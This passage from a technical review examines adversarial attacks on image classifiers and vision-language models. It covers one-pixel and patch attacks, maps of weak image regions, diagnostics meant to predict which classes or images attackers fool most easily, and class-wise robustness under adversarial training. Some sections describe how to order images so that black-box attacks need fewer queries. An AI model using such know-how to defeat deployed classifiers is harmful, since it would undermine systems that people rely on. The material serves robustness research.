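Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, studied the smallest possible part of an image. A one-pixel attack changes a single pixel as much as necessary. Among 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, it flipped 2,934 for LeNet, a small early network, and 1,638 for a ResNet. For each of these images, they then applied the same colour change to a neighbouring pixel, and separately to a random one:

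| Pixel changed | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixel | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| One of the eight neighbours | 33.1% | 31.3% |

Changing the neighbouring pixels worked far better than changing random ones, so Vargas and Su concluded that the weakness lies in receptive fields. A unit's receptive field is the area of the input it responds to. In a layer where each unit covers a window of 3 by 3 pixels, every pixel away from the border falls within nine windows and shares six of them with the pixel to its right, so changing either pixel affects many of the same units.

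The results show that weak pixels cluster, but about two-thirds of the changes to neighbours failed, so the paper goes too far when it calls nearby pixels "equally vulnerable". The photographs themselves could also explain the clustering. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours and belong to the same object, so changing either could have a similar effect whatever the network's windows look like. Vargas and Su take the similar rates for two very different networks as support for their view, but those rates fit this other explanation at least as well. Measuring how success falls with distance, in networks with different window sizes, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

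Tracing how far the change to one pixel spread through the network's layers showed that some failed changes spread as strongly as successful ones. One of these failed changes lowered confidence from 99% to 52%, while another lowered it only from 100% to 99%. A large effect on the network's internal values is therefore not enough to identify a weak pixel.

On average, the successful changes were closer to the centre of the image. *Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) likewise found that vulnerable areas were mainly in or around the object, but it illustrates this with maps of two images that the network had already misclassified.

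### Parts that the network doesn't know

Competence maps are meant to show which parts of an image are unlike anything in the training data. *Understanding the Dependence of Perception Model Competency on Regions in an Image* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024) starts with a competency score for the whole image. This score is the estimated probability that the image resembles the training data, multiplied by the estimated probability that the label is right if it does. The paper then compares five methods for finding the parts responsible for a low score. Most of these methods first divide the image into segments of similar appearance.

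The methods had to mark astronauts and buildings on a simulated moon, the digit 2 on German speed-limit signs, and the surroundings of a pavilion in a park. The training images contained none of these. The table shows the percentage of pixels that each method correctly marked as familiar or unfamiliar.

| Method | What it does | Moon | Signs | Park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping | Scores each cell of a grid separately | 71.3% | 22.2% | 37.8% |
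| Masking | Hides everything except one segment | 84.0% | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Perturbation | Hides one segment and checks whether the score rises | 83.5% | 83.8% | 37.7% |
| Gradients | Calculates how fast the score changes with the pixels | 82.2% | 84.0% | 77.1% |
| Reconstruction | Hides a segment and measures how badly a second network fills it in | 96.2% | 92.2% | 75.6% |

Reconstruction looks best overall, but its accuracy figure for signs is misleading. Judging from the paper's other accuracy figures, the digit 2 covers only about 3.5% of the pixels, so a blank map would be right for about 96% of them. Reconstruction found 58% of the digit's pixels, and only 26% of the pixels it marked belonged to the digit. Pohland and Tomlin point out that a 2 looks much like a 3, which was in the network's training data.

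A follow-up, *PaRCE* (Pohland and Tomlin, 2024), turns the reconstruction error for each segment into an estimated probability that the classifier is right. It calibrates these probabilities so that their average matches the classifier's accuracy on a separate set of ordinary images. This makes them easier to interpret, but the calibration uses no attacked images.

### Unfamiliar and attackable parts

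In a linear classifier, the effect of a small change to part of an image depends on the weights there and hardly at all on what the part shows. Suppose the score for "cat" is 1 higher than the score for "dog". The cat's face and an ornament next to it each cover 100 pixel values, and the ornament is unlike anything in the training data. The weight difference between the two classes is 0.5 for each value in the face and 0.01 for each value in the ornament. With an L-infinity budget of 8/255, changes to the face can shift the score gap by up to 1.57, enough to flip the label, while changes to the ornament can shift it by only 0.03. A competence map should still mark the ornament because it is unfamiliar, even though the face is the weak part.

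Deep networks have no such fixed weights, so an unfamiliar part could be sensitive or harmless. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing competence maps with vulnerability maps of the same images. Such a comparison would need a baseline for chance overlap. If each map marked 20% of the pixels at random, they would share about 4% of the image, or 11% of all the pixels that either map marked. Both kinds of map may also mark the middle of the picture more often, so a fairer test would also compare each vulnerability map with competence maps from other images.

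*Localized Uncertainty Attacks* (2021) is the closest test. It changed only the parts of an image where a classifier was uncertain and reports success rates similar to those of ordinary attacks. Changing uncertain parts can therefore be enough for an attack, but this doesn't show that the same amount of change elsewhere would have been less effective. *DDSA* (2026) found that changing the pixels that mattered most for the prediction consistently raised the classifier's error more, which is hard to reconcile with the small overlap that Chattopadhyay and colleagues measured.

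Studies that measured uncertainty after an attack have had mixed results. *Uncertainty-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Semantic Segmentation* (2023), which studied networks that label every pixel, found higher uncertainty in the attacked regions. But *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) found that attacks made CLIP's predictions less uncertain on most of 16 datasets.

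### How stable the weak parts are

A weak part is more useful to know about if it stays weak in other images, in other networks and under other attacks. Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, measured how much position matters by pasting ready-made adversarial patches all over ImageNet photographs. These are the results on a ResNet-50 for two patches that each cover about 5% of the image:

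| Patch | Images flipped at a random position | Images flipped at one or more positions |
|---|---|---|
| "Plate" | 39% | 84% |
| "Electric guitar" | 32% | 94% |

The plate patch looks more dangerous than the guitar patch at random positions but is less dangerous when each is at its worst position, so a test at only one position could rank them wrongly. The object's location is only a partial guide to the worst position, because most of the worst positions were on the object but much of the object was not especially sensitive.

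The right-hand column doesn't prove that each image has a distinct weak part, because each map covers up to 12,544 positions and the prediction for an image close to the decision boundary may flip at one of them by chance. It's unclear how many images the averages cover. Kimhi and colleagues ran about 110 million predictions, enough for roughly 8,800 full maps. Covering every combination of image, patch and size would take 1.5 million maps, though they describe the benchmark as exhaustive. They also define a test of whether the same positions are weak in other networks, but report no results for it.

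Some evidence suggests that whole classes keep a similar sensitivity to object and background noise across networks. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) added random noise separately to the object and the background. Its score is the accuracy with noise on the background minus the accuracy with noise on the object, divided by the largest difference possible with the same average. If accuracy is 80% with noise on the background and 60% with noise on the object, the average is 70% and the largest possible difference is 60 points, so the score is 20/60 = 0.33. A negative score means that noise in the background does more harm. Ships and birds had low scores in all five networks compared, and many of their images were more sensitive to noise in the background.

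An attacker can also fool a classifier by changing the background. *Noise or Signal* (2020) found that adversarially chosen backgrounds could fool classifiers on 87.5% of images, so a map that covers only the object may miss the weak part.

A slight change in framing can change how a network classifies an image. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines unaltered ImageNet photographs that an ordinary network got wrong and an adversarially trained one got right. For a pair of ResNet-50 networks, 2,140 of 50,000 photographs fit this description. Cropping 2% from the edges removed about a third of the photographs from this set, but nearly as many others entered it. Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors to fine detail that misleads the network only when it lines up with the rest of the picture. When they transplanted the fine detail into other photographs, the network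 gave those photographs the same wrong label only 0.17% of the time.

Some of this turnover is expected, since any small change will push images near a decision boundary across it in both directions. The photographs were also not under attack. Still, a map made for one framing of a picture may not hold for another. A tester can check this by remaking the map for slightly cropped copies and keeping only the parts that are weak in all of them.

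## How well the diagnostics predict successful attacks

Researchers who propose diagnostics that need no attack hope that classes which look weak on ordinary images are also easy to attack. The opposing view is that ordinary errors and vulnerability to attack are separate problems, so a diagnostic can detect the first and miss the second. An experiment could show which view is correct, but few published experiments make the comparison needed to do so.

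### What a fair test needs

The tester should compute the diagnostic and fix the ranking of classes before running any attack. Otherwise the tester can too easily adjust a temperature or a weighting until the ranking matches the attack results. It also helps to attack different images from those used to compute the diagnostic, because a class whose sample happened to contain many hard images would look weak on both the diagnostic and the attack.

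The choice of images also affects the measured success of an attack. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) drew 1,000 images at random from a pool of 19,025, repeated this 10,000 times, and recorded the lowest, highest and average attack success. A tester who picks different kinds of images for different classes could mistake the effect of that choice for a difference between the classes.

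A test of a diagnostic should measure either the attack success rate at a stated perturbation budget or the smallest perturbation that changes each image's predicted class. The attack must be strong enough that a class doesn't look safe merely because the attack missed adversarial examples that exist. The tester should check whether the diagnostic predicts this outcome better than clean accuracy, which anyone with labelled images can already compute.

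Finally, the test needs enough classes. With ten, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant at the 5% level, and the test would fail to detect a true correlation of 0.5 about seven times in ten. With 100 classes, the threshold falls to about 0.20. Testing 17 networks on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 doesn't provide 170 independent results, because the same classes tend to be difficult for different networks.

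A diagnostic that ranks networks correctly by robustness can still rank their classes incorrectly, so it has to be tested on classes as well. Suppose network A has a robust accuracy of 20% on cats and 40% on dogs, while network B has 50% and 70%. A diagnostic whose higher scores predict greater robustness gives A 0.4 for cats and 0.2 for dogs, and gives B 0.7 and 0.5. The average scores, 0.3 for A and 0.6 for B, correctly rank B as more robust, but in both networks dogs score lower than cats even though cats are the weaker class.

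### The clean-accuracy trap

Using robust accuracy as the outcome makes many diagnostics look better than they are. If two classes have clean accuracies of 95% and 75%, and an attack flips half of the correctly classified images in each, their robust accuracies are 47.5% and 37.5%. The ten-point gap comes entirely from clean accuracy, because the attack success rate is 50% for both. If all ten classes in a test had that same success rate, a score that only ranked them by clean accuracy would have a perfect rank correlation with robust accuracy.

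The attack success rate avoids this problem, but it still depends partly on clean accuracy. If a network misclassifies half of its cat pictures, the attack success rate is measured only on the other half, which are probably the clearest. A class with many errors can therefore look harder to attack than it would if the network had also classified the difficult pictures correctly.

A tester can use a partial correlation to estimate what a diagnostic adds to clean accuracy. Let S be the diagnostic's weakness score for each class, A the attack success rate, and E the error rate on unaltered images. If r stands for the correlation between two of these, then:

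**partial correlation of S and A = (r(S,A) − r(S,E) × r(A,E)) / √((1 − r(S,E)²) × (1 − r(A,E)²))**

A diagnostic can correlate with attack success mainly because both correlate with the ordinary error rate. For example, if the diagnostic and attack success have a correlation of 0.7 with each other and each has a correlation of 0.8 with the error rate, their partial correlation controlling for the error rate is (0.7 − 0.64) / 0.36 ≈ 0.17.

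### Representation quality and the size of attacks

The most extensive test on individual classes is in *Transferability of features for neural networks links to adversarial attacks and defences* (Kotyan, Matsuki and Vargas, 2022). They propose that a network with good internal features should describe an unfamiliar object consistently in terms of the classes it was trained on. For example, a network trained without giant pandas might classify every panda as mostly bear and partly zebra.

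To measure this for one class, they train a new network without any images of that class, show it the missing class, and record its confidences in the remaining classes. They then compute two scores:

- **The Davies–Bouldin Metric (DBM)** measures how much the confidences vary between images. It is the root mean square distance of each image's list of confidences from the average list. If the network calls half of the pandas "bear" and half "zebra", with full confidence each time, the DBM is 0.71. If it gives every panda 0.6 for "bear" and 0.4 for "zebra", the DBM is 0.
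- **The Amalgam Metric (AM)** compares the new network with an ordinary one trained on all the classes. For each network, it adds up the confidences in every class except the missing one over all the images. The AM is the total absolute difference between the two sets of sums, divided by the number of remaining classes.

Kotyan and colleagues treat low values of both scores as good. They computed the scores for each of ten classes in 12 networks: eight trained on CIFAR-10, two on pictures of clothing, and two on a version of ImageNet with its classes merged into ten. They then attacked ordinary versions of the networks in five ways. For each network and attack, they calculated the correlation between each score and the average L2 size of the changes for each class, which gave 60 tests per score.

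If poor features make a class easy to attack, attacks on classes with high scores should need only small changes to succeed, so the correlations should be negative. The table shows the number of tests significant at the 5% level.

| Attack | DBM, significant (of 12) | AM, significant (of 12) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient method | 3 | 10 |
| Basic iterative method | 3 | 4 |
| Projected gradient descent | 3 | 4 |
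| DeepFool | 1 | 9 |
| NewtonFool | 1 | 9 |
| Total (of 60) | 11 | 36 |

All 60 DBM correlations are negative, as the theory predicts, but only 11 are significant. Chance alone would produce about three significant results in 60 independent tests, so the relationship may be real, but these tests are far from independent. They reuse the same few sets of classes, and two of the attacks, the basic iterative method and projected gradient descent, gave almost identical results. Five of the 11 significant correlations also come from a single network.

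The AM has more significant results, but they are in the opposite direction from the one expected. All 36 are positive, so the classes with a higher AM, and supposedly worse features, needed larger changes for an attack to succeed. Anyone who used a high AM to choose which classes to protect would often have chosen the ones that were hardest to attack.

This is probably because the AM mostly measured confidence. Each CIFAR-10 class has 6,000 images, so the confidences from the network that never saw the class add up to 6,000. The ordinary network gives most of its confidence to the true class, which the AM leaves out. Unless the remaining confidences are rescaled, the AM is roughly 6,000/9, or 667, times the average confidence in the true class. An earlier version of the study, *Representation Quality Of Neural Networks Links To Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2019), reports an average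 AM of 660 for the WideResNet network and 474 for the much less accurate LeNet, which would correspond to average confidences of 99% and 71%.

The 2022 paper gives much lower AM values for CIFAR-10 than the earlier version, which suggests that Kotyan and colleagues changed the calculation, but the correlations are identical in both. The earlier version also compared the AM with the fall in true-class confidence under attack. With projected gradient descent, the correlation was between 0.91 and 1.00 for all ten networks trained on CIFAR-10 or clothing images. Such high correlations would be expected if the AM measures initial confidence, since an attack that pushes confidence close to zero lowers it by nearly its initial value.

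On this reading, the AM results indirectly support confidence scores, because classes with higher average confidence needed larger changes. But average confidence also tends to be higher in classes with fewer errors, and the correlations do not control for clean accuracy.

The size of DeepFool's changes may also be a poor guide to the distance to the decision boundary. On the AllConv network, the average change was 487 with DeepFool and 61 with NewtonFool (apparently on a 0–255 pixel scale). If both averages cover the same images, DeepFool's changes were about eight times larger than necessary.

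Kotyan and colleagues also found that adversarial training lowered the average DBM in seven of eight network designs, and concluded that more robust networks have better features. Lower confidence could also explain the drop, since moving every list of confidences halfway towards an even spread halves the DBM. Across the eight ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, the DBM has no consistent relationship with the average size of the change. The rank correlation is −0.55 for projected gradient descent and 0.31 for DeepFool, and neither is significant.

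Even a reliable DBM would take a lot of computation, because it requires training a new network for each class, or 1,000 networks for ImageNet.

### Where attacked ImageNet pictures end up

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied the wrong labels that attacks produce. They started with 19,025 pictures that seven networks all classified correctly. They altered the pictures to fool one network, using projected gradient descent or the Carlini-Wagner attack, and checked whether the altered pictures also fooled the others. This gave 289,244 attacks that transferred.

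In 71% of these, the wrong label was already among the network's five highest-scoring labels for the unaltered picture. One of the five is the correct label, so only four wrong labels account for this figure. If attacks spread evenly over all 999 wrong labels, those four would receive 0.4%. (The paper's text gives a count of 215,717, which is nearer 75%, but its table gives 71.1%.)

Ozbulak and colleagues also grouped the classes by meaning and measured how often an attacked picture's new label stayed within its original group. The second column below shows the rate expected if the new labels were spread evenly over all wrong classes.

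| Group | Expected within group | Observed within group | In the original top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canines (130 classes) | 12.9% | 84.6% | 75.7% |
| Birds (59) | 5.8% | 71.4% | 71.3% |
| Felines (13) | 1.2% | 51.3% | 75.9% |
| Aircraft (4) | 0.3% | 15.4% | 62.2% |
| Mechanisms (12) | 1.1% | 1.6% | 63.8% |

The network's scores predicted an attacked image's new label more reliably than the meanings of the labels did. Images of mechanisms were rarely relabeled as other mechanisms, but the new label was among the network's top five classes 64% of the time. This supports the idea behind Pan and colleagues' adversarial map, that attacks tend to move images to nearby classes, although here the nearby classes differ from image to image.

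Predicting which label an attacked picture will receive is different from predicting whether the attack will succeed. A network could mistake huskies for malamutes every time an attack succeeds, even if attacks on huskies very rarely succeed. The result also applies to transferred attacks with a large budget (38/255 for projected gradient descent), and an attacker with full access to the network can aim at other labels.

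### A comparison without ordinary errors

Ozbulak and colleagues published counts that allow another test, which they did not run. All seven networks classified every one of the 19,025 pictures correctly, so ordinary errors cannot explain differences in how easily attacks succeeded. Dividing each group's number of successful attacks by its number of pictures gives a rough measure of how easy the group is to attack.

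The share of a group's pictures that passed the initial filter measures how hard the group is to classify without an attack. ImageNet has 50 test pictures per class, so the 59 bird classes have 2,950 pictures, of which 1,937 (66%) passed.

| Group | Pictures all seven networks got right | Successful attacks per remaining picture |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 66% | 11.6 |
| Fungi | 65% | 10.2 |
| Aircraft | 51% | 18.7 |
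| Stringed instruments | 40% | 10.5 |
| Canines | 38% | 21.3 |
| Garments | 25% | 21.1 |
| Weapons | 20% | 13.2 |
| Beverages | 20% | 30.7 |

Across the 35 most specific groups in the paper's full table, the share of pictures that failed the filter has a rank correlation of about 0.39 with the number of successful attacks per remaining picture. So groups with more ordinary errors seem easier to attack, even when the comparison excludes those errors.

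Pass rate is too loosely related to attack success to identify weak groups reliably. Weapons and beverages had the same pass rate, but attacks on the beverage pictures that passed succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on the weapon pictures that passed. Stringed instruments and canines show a similar gap. The groups also vary greatly in size, and a picture passed only if all seven networks classified it correctly, so the pass rate is not the clean accuracy of any one network. Still, comparing pass rates with attack success comes closer to a fair test than a correlation with robust accuracy.

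### Predicting which images take least effort

Evidence on single images is stronger. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (2019) considers an attacker who wants to fool a black-box classifier on as many images as possible with a limited number of queries. The attacker queries the classifier once per image, ranks the images by the results, and attacks those that look easiest first.

For untargeted attacks, the ranking uses the logarithm of the confidence in the true class minus the logarithm of the highest other confidence. With softmax, this equals the margin. For targeted attacks, it uses the gap between the target class and the highest-scoring other class. The table gives the average number of queries needed with AutoZOOM, an attack that estimates gradients from queries. The last column assumes the attacker knows the best order in advance.

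| Network | Images fooled | Ranked order | Random order | Best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 10 of 1,000 | 1,070 | 25,005 | 34 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarially trained | 100 of 1,000 | 3,502 | 261,883 | 2,002 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 1 of 100 | 32,490 | 22,178 | 7,492 |
| ImageNet, ordinary training | 10 of 100 | 257,594 | 421,365 | 114,832 |

On CIFAR-10, the margin predicted very well which images were easy to attack. Scoring the images presumably took about 1,000 of the 1,070 queries, which would leave only 70 for attacking ten of them successfully. The comparison with random order exaggerates the benefit, because the random attacker keeps working on each resistant image until the query limit. An attacker who gave up sooner would waste fewer queries.

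On ImageNet, the ranking was worse than random order for the first image and saved 39% of the queries for the first ten. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* suggests that the network had overfitted to natural images, so its scores for them poorly predict how much effort an attack will take. The two tests also differ in that the CIFAR-10 attacks were untargeted while the ImageNet attacks were targeted, and the ImageNet test used only 100 images.

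The good result on the adversarially trained network fits the earlier tests of margin consistency, but neither shows that margins work for ordinary networks.

An attacker can also use attacks on substitute networks to help rank images, without attacking the network under test. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the attacker first tried images that had taken few steps of projected gradient descent to fool three ordinary substitutes. Finding ten altered images that also fooled the CIFAR-10 network took about 20 queries, compared with 101 when the attacker tried images in random order.

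A good ranking of images can still produce a poor ranking of classes. If the margin overstates the safety of every cat image by the same small amount, the order within the cat class won't change, but the class as a whole will look too safe.

### Scores for whole test sets and networks

Hemmati, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *Volatility in Certainty (VC)*, propose a score that needs no labels. It works as follows:

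1. For each image, subtract the second-highest confidence from the highest.
2. Sort these gaps from smallest to largest.
3. Divide each gap by the one before it, take the logarithm and square it.
4. Average the results over the middle 60% of the list.

Neighbouring gaps of 0.50 and 0.60 contribute (ln 1.2)² = 0.033, while gaps of 0.90 and 0.91 contribute 0.0001. A high VC therefore means the network's certainty rises unevenly from one image to the next.

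Hemmati and colleagues tested two networks on handwritten digits and one on CIFAR-10. In one experiment, they replaced up to 100 of 1,000 ordinary images with images attacked by FGSM. As they replaced more images, accuracy fell and VC rose. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of VC was about −0.94 for the digit networks and −0.89 for the CIFAR-10 network. In another experiment, they attacked all 10,000 test images with budgets from 0 to 0.03, and the correlations were −0.95, −0.99 and −0.85.

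These figures are high partly because of how the experiments work. Hemmati and colleagues increased the strength or amount of the attack in steps, each of which lowered accuracy, so any score that responds steadily to the attack will correlate strongly with accuracy. They also computed VC on sets that already contained attacked images, so the experiments test whether VC can detect an attack in progress, not whether VC on ordinary images can predict which classes an attacker will succeed against.

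Two features of VC would make such a forecast difficult. If every gap in a set were half as large, the network would be less certain about every image, but VC would barely change because the ratios between neighbouring gaps would stay the same. VC also falls as the number of images grows, because sorted gaps lie closer together in a larger set. Ten times as many images would lower it to roughly a hundredth of its value, so comparing classes would require equal numbers of images.

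Hemmati and colleagues also tested only FGSM attacks. Because VC depends only on confidences, it may miss projected gradient descent attacks, as plain confidence did in Capelli and colleagues' tests.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Meyers, 2025), a doctoral thesis from Umeå University, concludes that common robustness metrics are poor indicators of how models perform against real-world attackers. Meyers proposes an alternative, the Training Rate and Survival Heuristic (TRASH), which is meant to predict failure under attack so that developers can reject vulnerable network designs early.

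The "survival" in the name refers to survival analysis, a branch of statistics that models how long something lasts before it fails. This suits security because an attack that takes a second is a greater threat than one that takes a week. Meyers also reports that attackers often have a computational advantage over defenders.

But TRASH assesses whole models, so a developer could use it to reject bad designs and still deploy a network that is very weak on cats. It could naturally be extended to record how long each class survives an attack, similar to the step counts that Sun and colleagues average for each class.

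### The tests side by side

The table compares these tests with the main ones from earlier sections.

| Diagnostic | What the test ranked or predicted | Attack | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-answer trust | Classes and networks | None | No test against attacks |
| Class distance in the representation | Source classes | Strong attack, 8/255 | Classes closer to others tended to have lower robust accuracy |
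| DBM (Kotyan and colleagues) | Source classes | Five attacks | Expected direction, but significant in only 11 of 60 tests |
| AM (Kotyan and colleagues) | Source classes | Five attacks | Significant in 36 of 60 tests, in the wrong direction |
| Hopping distance | Target classes | FGSM | 55% to 99.9% of attacked images reached four named classes |
| Original top five labels (Ozbulak and colleagues) | Wrong label for each image | Two transferred attacks | Contained the new label in 71% of successful attacks |
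| GREAT Score | Groups of faces | Black-box, 100 queries | Found the weaker group in both pairs |
| Margin, in margin-consistency tests | Images | FAB | AUC of 0.91 to 0.99 for all but two adversarially trained networks |
| Margin or target-class gap (*Hybrid Batch Attacks*) | Images | AutoZOOM | Very good on one network, much weaker on another |
| Combined trust score | Images | None as an outcome | Tested only against ordinary mistakes |
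| GF-Score | Networks | AutoAttack | Reported rank correlations of 0.87 and 1.00 with robust accuracy |
| VC (Hemmati and colleagues) | Test sets containing attacked images | FGSM | Correlations of −0.85 to −0.99 with accuracy |

The best results are for single images in adversarially trained networks. For source classes, none of the tests in the table compares the diagnostic with clean accuracy as a predictor of attack success.

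A proper test would not be difficult to run, since CIFAR-100 has 100 classes and adversarially trained networks for it are downloadable. The main obstacle is noise, because each class has only 100 test images. If a network classifies 80 of them correctly and an attack succeeds on half of those, the attack success rate has a standard error of about 5.6 percentage points. Noise of this size would weaken the measured correlation even for a good diagnostic.

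### Vision-language models

Published class-by-class tests are hard to find for vision-language models such as CLIP. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) reports results for whole datasets, for CLIP with and without the paper's own defence. The attack success rates below are calculated from the reported clean and robust accuracies using the identity from the first section.

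| Dataset | CLIP, clean accuracy | CLIP, robust accuracy | CLIP, attack success | Defended, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford Pets | 87.4% | 1.0% | 98.8% | 4.0% |
| Caltech101 | 85.7% | 14.7% | 82.9% | 4.6% |
| Flowers102 | 65.5% | 1.1% | 98.3% | 12.8% |
| ImageNet | 59.7% | 1.2% | 98.1% | 11.4% |

Clean accuracy predicts attack success poorly in the undefended model. CLIP's clean accuracy is about the same on Pets and Caltech101, but its robust accuracy is 14 times as high on Caltech101. With the defence, Pets goes from the highest attack success rate of the four datasets to the lowest, so a ranking of datasets by attack success for one version of a model may not hold for another.

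Without a defense, the attack success rates for Pets, Flowers102 and ImageNet are too close to 100% to show clearly which dataset is weakest. A test on individual classes in CLIP would need an attack budget small enough that the attack still fails on some classes.

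## Whether weakness comes from the data or the model

If a classifier is weakest on cats, knowing the cause helps a developer predict whether its replacement will be too. If the cause lies in the data, for example because cats look like dogs, other networks trained on the same classes will probably also be weak on cats, and one diagnosis can apply to many networks. If the cause is one network's design or training, the tester has to diagnose every new model separately.

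### The case for the data

The same classes are repeatedly the weakest. The cat class came last in all 20 combinations of training method and attack that Tian and colleagues tried, and scored lowest in most of the networks that Shah and colleagues tested.

Similarity between classes is a plausible reason that some are weak. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* maps how an ordinary ResNet-18 represents images and finds cats close to dogs, birds and deer, and far from automobiles and trucks. The paper then attacks a second, adversarially trained ResNet-18 and finds that most of the confusion is among cats, dogs, birds, deer and frogs. The similarities in one network therefore helped predict the mistakes of another that was trained differently. However, both networks had the same architecture and were trained on the same images, and the paper warns that its mapping method can distort the distances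 between classes.

Lee and colleagues found that cats were the weakest class alongside other animals but the strongest alongside vehicles. This is better evidence because only the other classes changed. It supports the data view but also means that a diagnosis may not carry over to a classifier with a different list of labels.

### The case for the model

Networks trained on the same photographs can differ in where they are overconfident, as the trust scores of ResNet-50 and MobileNet-V2 showed. But those differences concern confidence, which is an uncertain guide to attacks. Stronger evidence comes from Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, who trained the same design of network on CIFAR-10 with and without adversarial training. These are the two classes with the most errors in the ordinary network and the two with the fewest:

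| Class | Clean error, ordinary training | Clean error, adversarial training | Robust error, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 11.3% | 34.8% | 82.7% |
| Dog | 10.0% | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| Ship | 3.5% | 6.4% | 40.8% |
| Automobile | 1.8% | 6.1% | 34.3% |

(Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy.) The gap in clean error between cats and automobiles grew from 9.5 to 28.7 points on the same pictures, so training affects the size of the gap. But the four classes are in the same order in all three columns, as we would expect if the data determined the order.

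The size of the gap also depends on how one measures it. Adversarial training multiplied the error for cats by 3.1 and the error for automobiles by 3.4, so the relative increase was no larger for cats. These tests also can't show whether ordinary training leaves some classes more robust than others, because the attack, with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, fooled the ordinary network on every image of every class.

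Xu and colleagues use a simple theoretical model to examine whether the wider gap is just a side effect of lower average accuracy. In this model, adversarial training widens the gap even though average accuracy hardly changes.

### Why adversarial training can widen the gap

The model has two equally common classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points. Every input value averages −η in the easy class and η in the hard class. The hard class is harder because it is more spread out, with a standard deviation K times as large. The classifier is linear, and an attacker can change each input value by up to ε, which is less than η. The argument has three steps:

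1. The best ordinary classifier puts its boundary where the two clouds are equally dense. More of the hard class ends up on the wrong side because its cloud is wider.
2. As in Lee and colleagues' theory, an attack in effect moves each cloud's centre towards the other by ε. Adversarial training is therefore the same as ordinary training on clouds centred at −(η − ε) and η − ε.
3. When the clouds move closer together, the best boundary shifts towards the hard class. Cutting into the thin edge of the wide cloud costs fewer errors than cutting into the dense middle of the narrow one.

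With a single input value, and a standard deviation of 1 for the easy class, the boundary t is the solution between the two centres of

**(t + η)² = (t − η)² / K² + 2 ln K**

Take η = 2, K = 2 and an attack budget of 1. Ordinary training puts the boundary at −0.34. For adversarial training, replacing η with η − ε = 1 gives 0.24. The error rates are:

| Training | Clean error, easy class | Clean error, hard class | Robust error, easy class | Robust error, hard class |
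|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.8% | 12.1% | 25.5% | 25.1% |
| Adversarial | 1.3% | 18.9% | 10.8% | 35.2% |

The gap in clean error grows from about 7 to about 18 points, while the average rises only from 8.5% to 10.1%. Adversarial training lowers the average robust error from 25.3% to 23.0%, but it does so by making the easy class much safer and the hard class more vulnerable. Xu and colleagues prove only that the gap in clean error widens, but the hard class's robust error must also rise, because the boundary moves closer to that class's centre, leaving more of its points within the attacker's reach.

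The proof makes strong assumptions: two classes of equal size, each forming a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction, and the best possible linear classifier. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (2022) calls this setting a toy example, and also analyses classes of unequal size and other ways of measuring the attack.

The theory also doesn't fit CIFAR-10 very well. It predicts that adversarial training lowers the clean error of the easy class, but the error for automobiles more than tripled. And Lee and colleagues found that a class's robust accuracy was related to its distance from other classes, not to its spread. So the theory shows that adversarial training can widen a gap, but not that this is the main reason cats are weak.

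The difference in spread between the two classes comes from the data, and without it (K = 1) the best boundary would treat them equally. The data limit which combinations of error rates are possible, and training determines which one results by setting the position of the boundary. *Combining Adversaries with Anti-adversaries in Training* (2023) shows that, in the same two-class setting, a developer can tune the gap between the classes by training them against attacks of different sizes. In the numerical example, a boundary at −0.33 would give both classes a robust error of 25.2%. Compared with standard adversarial training, the hard class's error would fall by 10 points, the easy class's would rise by 14, and the average would rise by about 2.

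### Repair as a test

If a developer can strengthen a weak class by changing only the training, the data did not make its weakness unavoidable. But the effect on the other classes also matters, as the example shows. If they get weaker, the new training may only have shifted weakness from one class to others, within limits set by the data. If they don't, the old network was weaker on that class than it had to be, and the extra weakness did not come from the data.

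Xu and colleagues proposed an early repair method that checks each class on separate validation images during training. If a class has too many errors, the method gives it more weight or trains it against larger changes to its images. Under projected gradient descent attacks, this raised robust accuracy on the worst class from 17.3% to 30.5% and the average from 43.6% to 47.3%, while average clean accuracy fell by 1.5 points. More weight alone was not enough, because when they increased the weight on attack errors for deer, attacks could flip fewer correctly classified deer, but the network misclassified more deer without any attack. Training against larger changes avoided that problem.

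*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* introduces a method called class-optimal distribution training. In place of the average loss, it minimises

**average class loss + √(h × variance of the class losses)**

where each class loss is measured on attacked images and h sets how much the differences between classes matter. This is equivalent to giving more weight to classes with high losses. For example, if four classes have losses of 1, 1, 1 and 3, and h is 0.3 (the paper's setting for ResNet-18), the last class gets 49% of the weight and the others get 17% each.

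Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, use the whole confusion matrix of a classifier under attack. They set the entries for correct answers to zero, so each column shows how often images of one class get each wrong label. The largest column total is the robust error of the worst class. They prove that this error on new images is at most a constant times the spectral norm of the matrix on training images, plus a term that depends on the network and the amount of training data. The spectral norm is the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector. Their training method therefore penalises this norm. Gradient-based training cannot use error counts, which change in jumps, so they substitute a smooth measure of how wrong each answer is.

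With ten classes, the constant can be as high as √10 (about 3.2). Jin and colleagues argue that it is close to 1 in practice, since it never exceeded 1.16 in a million random matrices. But random matrices have errors in every class. If only one class has errors, spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the constant has to be 3, so the bound can be loose when a single class is very weak.

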